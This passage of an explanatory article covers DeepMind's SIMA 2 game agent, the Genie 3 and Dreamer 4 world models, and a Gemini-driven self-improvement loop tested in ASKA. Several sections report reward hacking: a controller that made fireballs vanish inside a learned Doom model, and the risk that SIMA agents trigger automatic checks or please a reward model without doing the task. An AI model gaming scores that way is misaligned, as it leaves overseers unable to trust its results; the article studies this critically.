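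In these tests, Genie 3 received the agent's actions but not its instructions. Parker-Holder and Fruchter stress that it simulates what follows from those actions, like any other environment. A video generator asked to show someone walking to a forklift can produce that scene whatever keys the agent presses, so success would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. Without the instruction, Genie 3 can respond only to the key presses, and the agent has to steer towards the forklift itself.

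Keeping the goal out of the prompt may not be enough, because a world model trained mostly on successful play could learn to predict success too often. Hafner and colleagues guarded against both problems in their world model, Dreamer 4. They blocked information about the current task from reaching its predictions, and they trained those predictions on a representative sample of play, leaving out extra recordings chosen because the players had succeeded.

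### What a generated world lacks

Minecraft stores the amount of wood a player carries as a number that a program can read. A Genie world has no such game state. It consists of the frames so far and the network's internal calculations, and nobody has a list of which calculations represent "three logs". Information that leaves the screen can also disappear. heise online's *Genie 3* gives the example of GameNGen, an earlier Google model that imitates the shooter Doom. Within seconds, it loses the player's ammunition count and the positions of unseen enemies.

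Most of the usual ways to confirm success don't work in a Genie world, because it has no game state for a program to read. Checking for on-screen messages, as the SIMA team does in commercial games, is also unreliable, since Genie 3 often produces legible text only when the prompt contains the words. A person or another model therefore has to watch the video and decide whether the agent did what it was told, which is how Gemini later scored SIMA 2. That judge can only assess what the video shows. In a real game, an agent might appear to pick up a log while its inventory stays empty, and a program could catch the mistake by checking the inventory, but a Genie world has no separate inventory to check.

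Limited memory rules out long projects. If an agent leaves a hut, gathers wood for two minutes and comes back, the hut may look different or be gone. Sessions of a few minutes are also too short for much of what people do in survival games, such as building a village.

The physics is not dependable either. TechTalks mentions people who appear to walk backwards. It also reports the lead researchers' view that a simulation can reveal an unreliable agent but cannot guarantee that an agent will work in the real world. Even a failure needs checking, because the simulation may be at fault. For example, an agent may act correctly but fail to get through a door because the simulated door does not open.

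An agent can do very little in Genie 3 beyond moving around. According to Hafner and colleagues, Genie 3 accepts camera movements and a single general-purpose "interact" button, so they could not compare it with their own model on Minecraft tasks. An agent can practise walking to a forklift, but not choosing materials from a crafting menu. The user, not necessarily the agent, types the commands that change the weather or add objects. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, a later page about Genie 3, still lists restricted actions, short sessions and the difficulty of simulating several independent agents as limitations.

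### Learning to exploit a faulty world

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the score, including behaviour that works only because the world model is wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber encountered this problem in *World Models* (2018), using a Doom scenario in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a world model to predict what would happen next, including whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside that model.

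In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing in some games. In others, it moved in ways that made fireballs vanish as they began to form. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls this "playing the model, not the game". Neither trick works in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the learned world less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each prediction, and more randomness makes it harder to rely on a particular error. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

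| Temperature | Average score in the learned world | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in training did slightly worse than chance. At the lowest temperature, the fault was simpler than the disappearing fireballs. The monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to learn. In both cases, a high score inside the learned world did not reveal the fault. The researchers found the best temperature by testing in the real game.

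Unlike SIMA, Ha and Schmidhuber's controller could read the world model's internal values as well as its predicted frames. They compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. An agent that sees only the screen has fewer ways to find errors in the world model, but it could still learn a movement that makes a visible threat disappear.

### Dreamer 4: from a learned Minecraft to the real one

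Dreamer 4, also from Google DeepMind, shows that practice in an imperfect learned world can still pay off in the real game. Its predecessor, Dreamer 3, had learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft by playing the game itself, as *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes. Dreamer 4 learned without playing the real game at all. Hafner and colleagues gave it 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with the players' keyboard and mouse actions and a log of events such as mining iron ore. Training had three phases:

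1. The world model learns to predict Minecraft. A tokenizer with 400 million parameters compresses the video, and a dynamics model with 1.6 billion predicts the next frame from earlier frames and actions.
2. The agent learns to imitate the players on 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. It also learns to predict rewards, using the event log to tell when a player succeeded.
3. The agent practises inside the world model. Each attempt starts from a recorded moment and continues with generated frames. The reward predictor scores the attempt, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy while the world model stays fixed.

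In the third phase, the policy $\pi_\theta$ learns by minimising

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}[\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)]\;-\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}[\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)]\;+\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}})].$$

Here $a$ is the action taken in an imagined situation $s$, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the set of situations written beside it, and KL measures how much two policies differ. $\mathcal{D}^+$ contains the situations that turned out at least as well as the agent had predicted, and $\mathcal{D}^-$ contains those that turned out worse. The first two terms make actions from $\mathcal{D}^-$ less likely and actions from $\mathcal{D}^+$ more likely, with equal weight because $\alpha = 0.5$. The last term, with $\beta = 0.3$, penalises the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, the version that imitated human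 players. The researchers included this term to keep the agent's behaviour reasonable, but it probably also discourages exploits like the vanishing fireballs, since it keeps the agent near situations found in the world model's real training recordings.

They then tested the agent in the real game, in 1,000 random worlds, with an empty inventory and an hour to play. It found diamonds in 0.7 percent of attempts, which no earlier agent had done without practising in the real game. Success at making an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, is a better measure of what the imagined practice added. It rose from 16.9 percent of attempts after the imitation phase to 29.0 percent after practice in the world model, and the average time needed fell from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Success at easier steps hardly changed, because the agent could already do them. The researchers supplied the order of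 the subtasks, from collecting logs to mining the diamond, so the test did not measure whether the agent could plan or choose its own tasks.

The world model was also accurate enough for a human player, who completed 14 of 16 tasks in it, such as building a wall and riding a boat. In a large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, the player completed 5, partly because whole structures appeared after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model runs in real time on one graphics processor, but its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change by themselves.

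This accuracy came from training on one game with recorded actions, but the model needed only a small share of those actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied them for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model's predictions kept more than 80 percent of the benefit of having them all. A future model might therefore learn about many worlds from ordinary video, as the first Genie did, and learn precise controls from a much smaller set of recordings.

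Dreamer 4's developers could run its final test in Minecraft itself because the game exists outside the model. A warehouse generated by Genie 3 has no real counterpart. When SIMA 2 later trained in Genie 3 worlds, its developers could test it in other generated scenes, but they could not repeat the same task in a real version of the world where it had practised.

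## November 2025: SIMA 2 puts a Gemini model inside the agent

DeepMind trained SIMA 2 on human play and then on tasks with programmed checks. After this training, the agent completed about twice as many test tasks as SIMA 1, even before it began to improve itself by practising on its own in ASKA and Genie 3 worlds. DeepMind announced SIMA 2 in November 2025 as a research preview for a small group of academics and game developers, and published the technical report in December.

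### One model for seeing, talking and acting

SIMA 1 joined separate networks for vision, language and control. SIMA 2 handles all three with a single network, a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, which is one of the smaller and faster Gemini models. The SIMA Team chose it over the more capable Gemini Pro because a game keeps running while the agent computes its next move.

The agent receives 720p frames from the game. At intervals, the newest frame is added to a history that also contains the user's instructions and the agent's earlier replies and reasoning. The model reads this history and writes text in a fixed format, which an ordinary program converts into key presses, mouse movements, messages to the user or private reasoning. The agent can use 96 keys, the mouse buttons and a set of small mouse movements. At each step it can produce any mixture of these outputs, including reasoning alone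 or actions alone.

In one example from *SIMA 2*, a user tells the agent to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato". The agent first writes a private note that this must be the red house down the street on the right. The note stays in the history, so the model can use it when it writes the next key presses. SIMA 1, whose training annotations may never have mentioned a tomato, had no such intermediate step.

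Gemini normally takes text and images as input, so SIMA 2 can do several things that its game training did not cover. It follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its game recordings were annotated in English. It understands an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. A user can draw a path on a screenshot instead of describing it. In No Man's Sky, a user asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of. The agent walked over to one, read the on-screen text, and replied that they seemed to be plants containing carbon. The SIMA Team chose these examples as illustrations and did not measure how often the agent succeeds at each kind of request.

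### Learning from human play

Training started with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers further train an already trained model on examples of the output they want. Most of the examples were recordings of people playing. DeepMind again recorded people playing freely and in pairs, and added short exercises that began from a saved position with an instruction such as "Craft a stone axe". An exercise ended when the player thought the task was done or time ran out. The team cut most recordings into short pieces, each with one instruction and the matching frames and actions, and used Gemini models to write additional labels.

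The SIMA Team mixed these recordings with ordinary Gemini training data unrelated to games. Fine-tuning changes the weights that store what the model already knows, and key presses look very different from the text and images it first learned from. A model fine-tuned only on gameplay recordings can therefore lose its earlier abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The team found the mixture crucial for preserving dialogue, reasoning and image understanding.

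Recordings of play don't include the player's thoughts, so they cannot teach an agent to reason or talk while it acts. The team therefore created "bridge data". They selected a fairly small number of good recordings from all the training environments and had Gemini Pro add suitable reasoning and dialogue, based on what the player could see. For example, if a player looking for a campfire turns around, notices a glow and walks towards it, Gemini Pro might insert the thought "that could be a campfire" just before the player sets off. Some examples show a player correcting a mistake or carrying out several instructions in a row. Others include moments when the player does nothing, to teach the agent to stand still once it has finished.

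The thoughts in the bridge data are another model's reconstruction of what a player might have been thinking. Like instructions written after free play, they match the behaviour but did not cause it. SIMA 2 does write its reasoning before it acts, and in the tomato example the reasoning seems to have determined which house it chose. However, the team did not publish a test of whether removing or altering the reasoning changes the actions, so the agent's explanations may be a less reliable guide to its behaviour than they appear.

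### Reinforcement learning with programmed checks

The last stage was reinforcement learning, which SIMA 1's training did not include. Each task consisted of a saved position in a game, an instruction, and a program that checked whether the agent had succeeded. The agent received a reward if it had. It could also earn rewards by correctly answering questions about what was on the screen. Some tasks gave additional rewards meant to make the agent easier to control and better at following instructions.

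People supplied the tasks, directly or indirectly. DeepMind placed contractors at random points in the games and asked them to explore and suggest things to do there. The team also ran the checking programs over the recordings of human play. When a program detected a completed goal, the team paired that goal with a nearby saved position to make a new task. For example, if a player had collected wood, the agent could start nearby with the instruction to collect wood. The team then removed any task that people could not finish within a set time. People also wrote the questions and their answers, based on random screenshots.

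Imitation training had not measured whether the agent completed its tasks. With a programmed check, the agent can discover that its usual approach to a door fails and that a slightly different one works. The team did this only in the ten training environments, so ASKA and Minecraft remained unfamiliar to the agent. The rewards still came from programs and answers that people had written. In the later self-improvement loop, a Gemini model scored the agent instead.

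### Results in the training games

As with SIMA 1, programs scored some of the tests and people watching videos scored the rest. Five people now rated each video, because raters sometimes disagreed. For many commercial games, the team wrote at least ten times as many automatic tests as in 2024. They also made some tests stricter, so that in certain tasks the agent fails if it keeps pressing keys after reaching the goal. The team also included many more sequences of tasks, in which the agent fails the whole sequence if it fails one step. If the steps are independent, an agent that completes each step 80 percent of the time would complete a four-step sequence only about 41 percent of the time.

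SIMA 2 completed 65 percent of tasks in these tests, compared with 31 percent for SIMA 1 and 71 percent for human players, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). SIMA 2 therefore closed 34 points of the 40-point gap between SIMA 1 and human players.

The human players knew each game from helping to collect the training data, but they had to work within the agent's time limits, some as short as three seconds. They lost time through inattention at the start, slow connections and fiddly menus. DeepMind therefore also measured human performance without the limits, and it was higher. SiliconANGLE does not specify which condition its 71 percent refers to. With the limits, a human score partly measures how fast someone reacts, so an agent can come close to it without understanding the game as well as the person does.

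SIMA 2 improved on SIMA 1 by about the same amount on automatic tests as on tests where people judged videos of the agent. This is reassuring because SIMA 2 had trained on automatic checks and might have learned to trigger them without doing the task, as the agent could with SIMA 1's text detector. If it had, its scores should have risen much more on the automatic tests than on the human-judged ones.

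The cause of the improvement is less clear. SIMA 2 had a new underlying model, more kinds of data and a stage of reinforcement learning, and the team did not test how much each contributed to its play. It also trained on three games, Hydroneer, Wobbly Life and Space Engineers, that were not part of the main SIMA 1 agent's training in 2024. According to the announcement of *SIMA 2*, SIMA 1's score comes from the new and much harder tests, but DeepMind does not say there or in the technical report whether it retrained SIMA 1 on the additional games. If it did not, part of SIMA 2's lead comes from training on games that SIMA 1 had not trained on.

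Another experiment showed that Gemini's knowledge was not enough on its own. The team tested ordinary Gemini models, without game training, in the ten training environments. Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2 percent of the automatically checked tasks and Pro in 7.0 percent, even after considerable work on prompts to make them write actions in the right format. A model can have learned that an axe fells trees and still be unable to line up the axe with a tree by moving a mouse. These figures apply to the Gemini models of 2025, and the unfamiliar format may still have caused some of the failures. But the gap between 7 percent and SIMA 2's results is so large that most of the agent's skill at the controls must have come from training on games.

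SIMA 2 came closest to human players at handling objects and at interacting with things in the world, such as using a workbench. It was further behind at gathering resources and at combat. To hunt a deer in Valheim, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly. If the deer runs, the player has to chase it, which takes fast decisions and some luck. People also found combat difficult under the time limits and did much better without them.

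### Results in unfamiliar games

SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in both games that DeepMind held out for measured tests. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up something right next to it. When asked to find a campfire, it failed to apply what it had learned about campfires in other games. SIMA 2 looked around, saw what might be a campfire in the distance, walked up to it and reported that it had found one.

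The SIMA Team tested the agents in Minecraft on 50 types of task from MineDojo, a public collection of tests, with 15 starting situations for each type. SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 types, including mining coal and fighting zombies. SIMA 1 completed tasks of two types, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. An agent can complete a task from some starting situations and fail from others, so SIMA 2's 26 types don't amount to a success rate of 52 percent.

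To find out how hard these games are for beginners, DeepMind recruited people who played video games but had never played these two, and gave them written instructions for the controls and basic rules. On their first attempts, they succeeded at about 19 percent of 16 sampled MineDojo tasks and 32 percent of 25 sampled ASKA tasks. The team concluded that SIMA 2's initial ability in a new game is approaching that of a person.

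People's first attempts are the fairest comparison for an agent that has not trained on the game, but they exclude one of people's main advantages, which is learning as they play. The team noticed that players learned the rules and the layout of the world within two or three tasks, after which they no longer counted as beginners. SIMA 2 has only a short memory, and its network does not change while it plays, so a person's lead would probably grow over an afternoon. In Minecraft, the comparison also favours the agent because the recruits had never played the game, whereas Gemini had learned about it from the internet.

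The SIMA Team warns against reading too much into comparisons with people, because people and agents fail for different reasons. People more often ran out of time, while agents more often searched in the wrong places. Longer time limits would help people a good deal but might do little for an agent that keeps exploring the same area, so similar success rates can reflect quite different abilities.

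DeepMind also tried the agent in The Gunk, a story-driven game about cleaning up a polluted planet with a suction device. None of the training games had a similar tool. The agent saw the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on screen and worked out that it had to hold down the left mouse button. It got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game, with a person giving it instructions along the way. The test shows that SIMA 2 can carry out unfamiliar actions, but gives little evidence about whether it could have decided what to do next. The team also had it walk to landmarks in Genie 3 worlds before it had trained in any of those worlds.

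### How much general ability survived

Fine-tuning SIMA 2 to play games could have made it a worse language model, so the SIMA Team compared its scores with those of the original Gemini Flash-Lite on three tests unrelated to games. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write working programs. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a search engine.

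| Test | Change after supervised fine-tuning | Change after reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

Both columns show the change relative to the original model's score:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{original score}}{\text{original score}}.$$

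If the original model solved 60 percent of the AIME problems, for example, it would solve about 45 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 51 percent after reinforcement learning. The team published only the relative changes, so the real scores may differ from this example.

The SIMA 2 paper describes the losses in mathematics and science as "modest". That is reasonable compared with the results of training only on actions, which other researchers have found can destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation. SIMA 2 still talks, reasons and writes programs, and its loss in coding is small. But it gives about a fifth fewer correct answers in science and about a seventh fewer in mathematics than the model it came from, which is not a minor difference for a developer who wants a general assistant.

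The figure for science probably understates the loss. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing alone gives about 25 percent. If the original model scored 65 percent, a relative loss of 19.5 percent would bring it down to about 52 percent. Its lead over guessing would shrink from 40 points to about 27, a loss of almost a third.

The SIMA Team also reported that reinforcement learning caused no significant further loss. This is true of the average across the three tests, which barely changed, but the loss in coding doubled, the loss in science grew slightly and the mathematics score partly recovered. The recovery may be partly chance, since an AIME paper has only 15 questions and the team gave no margins of error.

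None of the three tests covers conversation or image understanding, which matter more to a game companion than competition mathematics does. The examples of dialogue and sketches suggest that SIMA 2 kept a lot of both abilities, but the team did not measure how much. They did establish that a model can learn to play well without losing most of its earlier abilities, though the loss varies a good deal by subject.

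### Gemini Pro as instructor

To make up for SIMA 2's weaker reasoning, the SIMA Team connected it to Gemini Pro, which is more capable but too slow to control a character directly. Every so often, Gemini Pro processes the recent video and sends SIMA 2 an instruction in ordinary language for what to do next. SIMA 2 carries it out with the keyboard and mouse while the game continues.

On each turn, Gemini Pro also writes a short summary of the situation, which it receives on its next turn. The summary lets the pair keep track of events that are no longer in the video either model can take in at once, as long as Gemini Pro included them. For instance, if the summary records that the player has collected enough wood, Gemini Pro can move on to stone even after the frames that showed the wood are gone.

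In the main demonstration, Gemini Pro and SIMA 2 received a diagram of the steps for building a campfire. Gemini Pro had to read the diagram, break the job into instructions and track progress, while SIMA 2 gathered wood and stone, opened the build menu and placed the fire. This comes close to DeepMind's 2024 goal of an agent that could follow a request to find resources and build a camp, though the diagram supplied the plan.

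In another demonstration, the user told the agent to do the opposite of every instruction that followed. When the user said "Jump", it stayed on the ground, and when told to close the inventory, it opened it. SIMA 2 alone usually responds to the latest instruction, so it would probably stop following the rule. In a guessing game, the user thought of an object somewhere in the world, and the agent walked around asking questions until it identified it.

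Gemini Pro had succeeded at only 7.0 percent of tasks when it operated the controls itself, so the arrangement gives each model the part it is better at. It also lets DeepMind substitute a newer Gemini model as instructor without retraining the player. The three demonstrations show that the combination can work, but they include no success rates or comparison with SIMA 2 working alone on the same tasks.

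### Remaining limits

SIMA 2 has a short memory because the team limited how much history the model receives to keep its responses fast. Each response takes longer when the model has more frames and text to process. If the agent sees a cave and walks on for a while, it may no longer have the cave in memory. This contributes to its weakness on long tasks with many steps, which also require it to check that each step worked before starting the next. Most of the measured tasks are far shorter than building a village in ASKA, so high scores on them are weak evidence of how well the agent would handle such projects.

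Precise control and understanding crowded 3D scenes also remain difficult. Both matter for DeepMind's longer-term aim of using such agents in robots. Frederic Besse, a research engineer on the project, said a robot needs a general understanding of the world and what has to be done, as well as control over its joints and wheels, SiliconANGLE reported. SIMA 2's training addresses understanding much more directly than control, since pressing a key to walk forward is very different from moving a leg. Togelius was open-minded about its use in robotics but noted that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games", according to NYU Tandon.

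Nine months after the launch, Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, still presented SIMA 2 as DeepMind's general game-playing agent and credited it with "human-like play". That description fits short tasks in familiar games better than tasks that take hours. They also described a research partnership that DeepMind had announced earlier in 2026 with the studio behind EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have shared one universe since 2003. Success in the game can depend on plans that take months and on remembering far more than fits into a model's input. The research will start in an offline copy of the game, away from live players, and its goals include longer memory, planning far ahead and learning new skills without forgetting old ones.

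## The self-improvement loop and its test in the game ASKA

When SIMA 2 first played ASKA, it could find a campfire but struggled with the crafting menu, which works quite differently from the ones in its training games. The usual remedy is to record people using the menu and train the agent on the recordings. The SIMA Team wanted an agent that could learn such skills by practicing on its own. They tested this in two experiments in ASKA, the first using a fixed list of tasks and the second using tasks that Gemini chose.

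### How the loop works

The full loop has three models: the SIMA 2 agent, a Gemini model that sets tasks (the task setter), and another Gemini model that scores the attempts (the reward model). The technical report, *SIMA 2*, describes training only for the agent. One round goes as follows:

1. The task setter observes the running game and proposes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from its current position.
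2. The agent attempts the task with the keyboard and mouse.
3. The reward model watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
4. The trajectory and its score go into a store of self-generated experience.
5. The agent trains on this store, which produces the next generation of the agent.
6. The results go back to the task setter, which can then set more tasks that exercise the agent's weak skills.

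In the first ASKA experiment, SIMA 2 learned to put out a campfire as one of a fixed list of tasks. The full loop could teach the same skill. Suppose the agent is standing in a camp, a few steps from a burning campfire. Based on this scene, the task setter gives the instruction "Extinguish the campfire". On its first attempt, the agent walks around the fire and opens its inventory, but the fire keeps burning, and the reward model gives it 20 points. On the second attempt, it opens the wrong menu, closes it and then puts out the fire, which earns 60 points. On the third, it walks straight to the fire and puts it out, which earns 85.

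These scores are invented, but they follow the team's scoring guide, which rewards an agent for completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. All three attempts go into the store. After training on them, the agent should be more likely to walk straight to the fire and put it out. Once it reliably scores high on this task, the task setter can move on to something the agent still does badly, such as crafting.

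The task setter can ask for almost anything the game allows, so engineers cannot write a checking program for every instruction in advance. The team therefore needed a way to score any task, which they call a universal reward function. Gemini scores each attempt using only the video and the instruction, following a scoring guide that the team had adjusted to agree with people's preferences between pairs of attempts.

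The team can change what the agent practises by changing the task setter's prompt. The task setter must also set tasks of the right difficulty. POET and XLand ran trial attempts at each new task and discarded tasks that were too easy or too hard. SIMA 2's task setter estimates from the current game state whether a task is achievable. This saves trial attempts, but the estimate can be wrong, for example if the task setter proposes sleeping in an unfinished shelter. The team add that a task setter can track the agent's performance during a session and choose tasks it is likely to learn from, much as OMNI did. They do not say whether they did this in ASKA.

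### Turning scores into training

The SIMA Team do not give the formula that the agent's training used. Two common methods would fit their description, and a simple version of either one minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,\le t}).$$

As in the imitation learning formula, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $a$ is an action and $o$ is what the agent has observed. But here the examples are the agent's own attempts, and each attempt $i$ has a weight $w_i$. A positive weight makes the actions in an attempt more likely, and a negative weight makes them less likely.

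With filtered imitation, the weight is 1 for every successful attempt and 0 for every failure. With a basic form of reinforcement learning, the weight is the attempt's score minus the average score. The average of the three campfire attempts is 55, which gives these weights:

| Attempt | Score | Weight in filtered imitation | Weight in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire keeps burning | 20 | 0 | −35 |
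| Wrong menu first, then success | 60 | 1 | 5 |
| Direct success | 85 | 1 | 30 |

Filtered imitation would teach the agent to copy both successes equally, including the detour through the wrong menu. Reinforcement learning would strongly favour the direct attempt and discourage the agent from repeating the failed one.

The choice of method matters most for tasks that the agent cannot yet do. Filtered imitation has nothing to copy until the agent succeeds once, perhaps by luck. Reinforcement learning can use failures if some score higher than others, for example because the agent reached the fire. Its basic version assumes that the current agent made all the attempts, so it needs a correction if the store also holds attempts by earlier generations. Without the formula, other researchers cannot tell how SIMA 2 got started on the tasks it initially failed.

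### Why DeepMind chose ASKA

In ASKA, the player founds a Viking settlement, gathers materials, builds houses and workshops, and gives villagers jobs. Its nine-person studio says on Steam that a program generates the game's world and that the game's systems play out over tens or even hundreds of hours.

The game was also recent. Thunderful's *ASKA Launches into Early Access!* (2024) announced its release on 20 June 2024. This matters for all three models in the loop. Gemini could draw on years of Minecraft guides and videos to choose sensible tasks and recognise success, but in ASKA it had to rely more on the screen and its general knowledge of survival games. The SIMA Team do not say when Gemini's training data ends, so the data may include some early material about ASKA.

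The team held ASKA out of SIMA 2's earlier training, but the game is similar to the ones the agent had trained on. One of them, Valheim, is also a Viking survival game. SIMA 2 had to learn what a rain collector looks like and where to click in ASKA's crafting menu, but it already had experience with crafting. The experiments tested whether the agent could learn a new game in a familiar genre. A game with very different goals and controls would have been a harder test.

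ASKA's developers have also released 12 major updates since its launch. The SIMA Team do not identify the version they used, so anyone who repeats the experiments may get different menus or rules.

### Practice on a fixed list of tasks

For the first experiment, people supplied a fixed list of tasks and the team left out the task setter. The tasks covered several kinds of skill:

| Skill | Examples |
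|---|---|
| Gathering resources | "Gather the berries", "Pick up the sticks" |
| Interacting with the world | "Go to sleep in the shelter", "Extinguish the campfire" |
| Navigation | "Go closer to the rain collector", "Go near the raw food silo" |
| Using menus | "Open the workshop hut menu", "View the tasks of the farm crop" |

A fixed list of tasks lets researchers compare one generation of the agent with the next. Suppose the first generation averages 40 points on tasks such as crafting an axe, and a later generation averages 70 on tasks such as picking up sticks. The later agent may have scored higher only because its tasks were easier. An agent's average can also fall as it improves if the task setter gives it harder tasks. When every generation attempts the same tasks, a steady rise in scores is good evidence that the agent has got better at them.

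The starting agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Its scores rose steadily over successive generations until it passed the threshold of 50 on every task. It learned to put out a campfire and to navigate to unfamiliar objects, including a rain collector and a workshop hut.

An agent could pass every task and still fail some attempts. The team does not state how many attempts went into each task's score. If each score is an average, a task with attempts scoring 90, 80 and 10 would get 60 points and pass despite one clear failure.

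The agent was also tested on the tasks it had practised, and the team do not report a separate list of ASKA tasks kept out of practice. The experiment therefore does not show whether learning to find the rain collector made the agent better at finding other buildings.

For comparison, the team recorded people who had played ASKA for at least several hours and scored their attempts with the same reward model. The agent's average score eventually exceeded theirs. On individual tasks, its scores were close to the human scores and sometimes higher.

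This does not mean SIMA 2 is a better ASKA player than those people. The tasks were short, while much of the game is about planning and running a village. The scoring may also have favoured the agent, since it had trained on scores from the same reward model that compared it with people. For example, a person who looks around the camp before putting out the fire might lose points for unnecessary actions. The agent had practised under this scoring for many rounds, and the team do not mention whether the players knew about it. A person might therefore complete the same tasks as the agent and still get a lower average score.

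The result also cannot be compared directly with the 32 percent success rate of the beginners who tried ASKA in the team's earlier tests, because they attempted a different set of tasks and programs judged whether they had succeeded.

### Letting Gemini choose the tasks

The second experiment used the full loop. The SIMA Team prompted the task setter to focus on skills that help a player advance in the game: gathering resources, crafting, using menus and building. The task setter also used the reward model's scores to find the agent's weaker skills, including crafting, and give it more practice in them. The agent learned to use ASKA's menu after a lot of practice.

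The team then tested how far the trained agent could get through the game's technology tree, the sequence in which a player unlocks new tools and buildings. They mapped the minimum steps from the start of a new game to summoning the first villager, which is a central part of ASKA. A person told the agent what to do at each stage. The agent built a shelter within the one-hour limit, the furthest point the team reported.

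Neither SIMA 1 nor the starting version of SIMA 2 got nearly as far. SIMA 1 could complete only the simplest tasks in ASKA. The starting version of SIMA 2 was more capable, but its trouble with the crafting menu probably limited its progress, since players have to craft tools early in a survival game.

This test is in one respect stronger evidence than the scores in the first experiment. Anyone watching the game can see whether the agent has built a shelter, so the result does not depend on the reward model's score. Building a shelter also requires combining several skills, so an agent that had only learned to produce videos the reward model scored highly probably could not have done it.

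However, the person giving the instructions decided when the agent should gather wood, craft a tool or start building, so the agent did not have to plan its own way through the game. The test measured whether it could carry out these steps, including ones it had failed at before. An hour is also a small part of a game that can last hundreds of hours, and the team do not report how far a person would get in an hour.

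It is also unclear how much the task setter contributed. SIMA 1 and the starting SIMA 2 had never practised in ASKA, so the comparison with them shows the effect of the whole loop. To measure the task setter's share, the team could have trained another copy of SIMA 2 for the same time on randomly chosen tasks. The AdA researchers had made such a comparison and found that careful selection clearly beat random choice. In the ASKA experiment, the agent may have learned to craft because the task setter identified that weakness, or because it practised crafting many times.

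### What the agent already had

In the abstract of *SIMA 2*, the team write that the agent can learn new skills "from scratch" in a new environment. The phrase is accurate only in a narrow sense. The agent had no recordings of people playing ASKA to learn from, and some of the skills it acquired there were new to it. But it already had a great deal of relevant knowledge and training, and people contributed to the experiments in several other ways:

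| Part of the work | What people contributed | Specific to ASKA? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's original training | Much of the text, images and video | Perhaps a little |
| Imitation learning | Recorded and labelled play in ten other environments | No |
| Bridge data | Recordings of play, to which Gemini Pro added reasoning and dialogue | No |
| Earlier reinforcement learning | Tasks, checking programs, questions and answers | No |
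| Reward model | The scoring guide and the human preferences behind it | Not specified |
| First experiment | The list of tasks | Yes |
| Second experiment | The prompt that told the task setter what to focus on | Yes |
| Technology tree test | Instructions during play | Yes |

The experienced players' recordings are not in the table because the team mention them only as a standard of comparison, not as training material.

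Elsewhere in the same paper, the SIMA Team use "from-scratch" for an earlier generation of agents, which started with untrained networks and generalised poorly. They contrast SIMA 2 sharply with those agents because it builds on Gemini. By that usage, SIMA 2 did not learn ASKA from scratch.

The agent's initial ability matters because an untrained agent would almost never put out a fire, and the loop would have nothing to reinforce if every attempt failed in the same way. SIMA 2 could already walk towards a visible object and respond to text on the screen, so it had a much better chance of reaching the fire and trying something useful.

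The experiments do not show how much of this preparation was necessary. The team could have tested this by running the loop with weaker versions of the agent, such as one trained on human recordings but not yet with reinforcement learning. If that version had improved just as much, developers could use the loop with less preparation. If it had made no progress, that would suggest the programmed checks and human-written tasks of the earlier stage were essential.

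The *SIMA 2* announcement describes the process more precisely in one passage, where it explains that the agent first learns from human demonstrations and can then learn new games entirely through its own play. But it also describes the agent as improving on tasks it had failed "entirely independently of human-generated demonstrations and intervention". As far as the published descriptions show, people did not demonstrate the ASKA tasks to the agent or score its practice attempts one by one. They did write the task list, the prompts and the scoring guide, all of which affected what it learned.

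### Missing details

The SIMA Team do not report how many attempts the agent made in either experiment. Human beginners learned the basics within two or three tasks, but SIMA 2 might have needed hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of attempts to learn to put out a fire. Knowing the number would also help readers judge whether later generations learn new skills from less practice than earlier ones, which would be a first sign of recursive self-improvement.

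The SIMA 2 report also does not state how much computing power the loop used. The loop has to run the agent, the task setter, the reward model and the game itself. The SIMA 1 report notes that each copy of a commercial game needs its own graphics processor. If the agent made 10,000 attempts of one minute each, a single copy of ASKA would have to run for about 167 hours, not counting the time for scoring and training. Running many copies at once would take less time, but the total amount of play would be the same. Depending on these costs, practice could be much cheaper than recording people, or more expensive.

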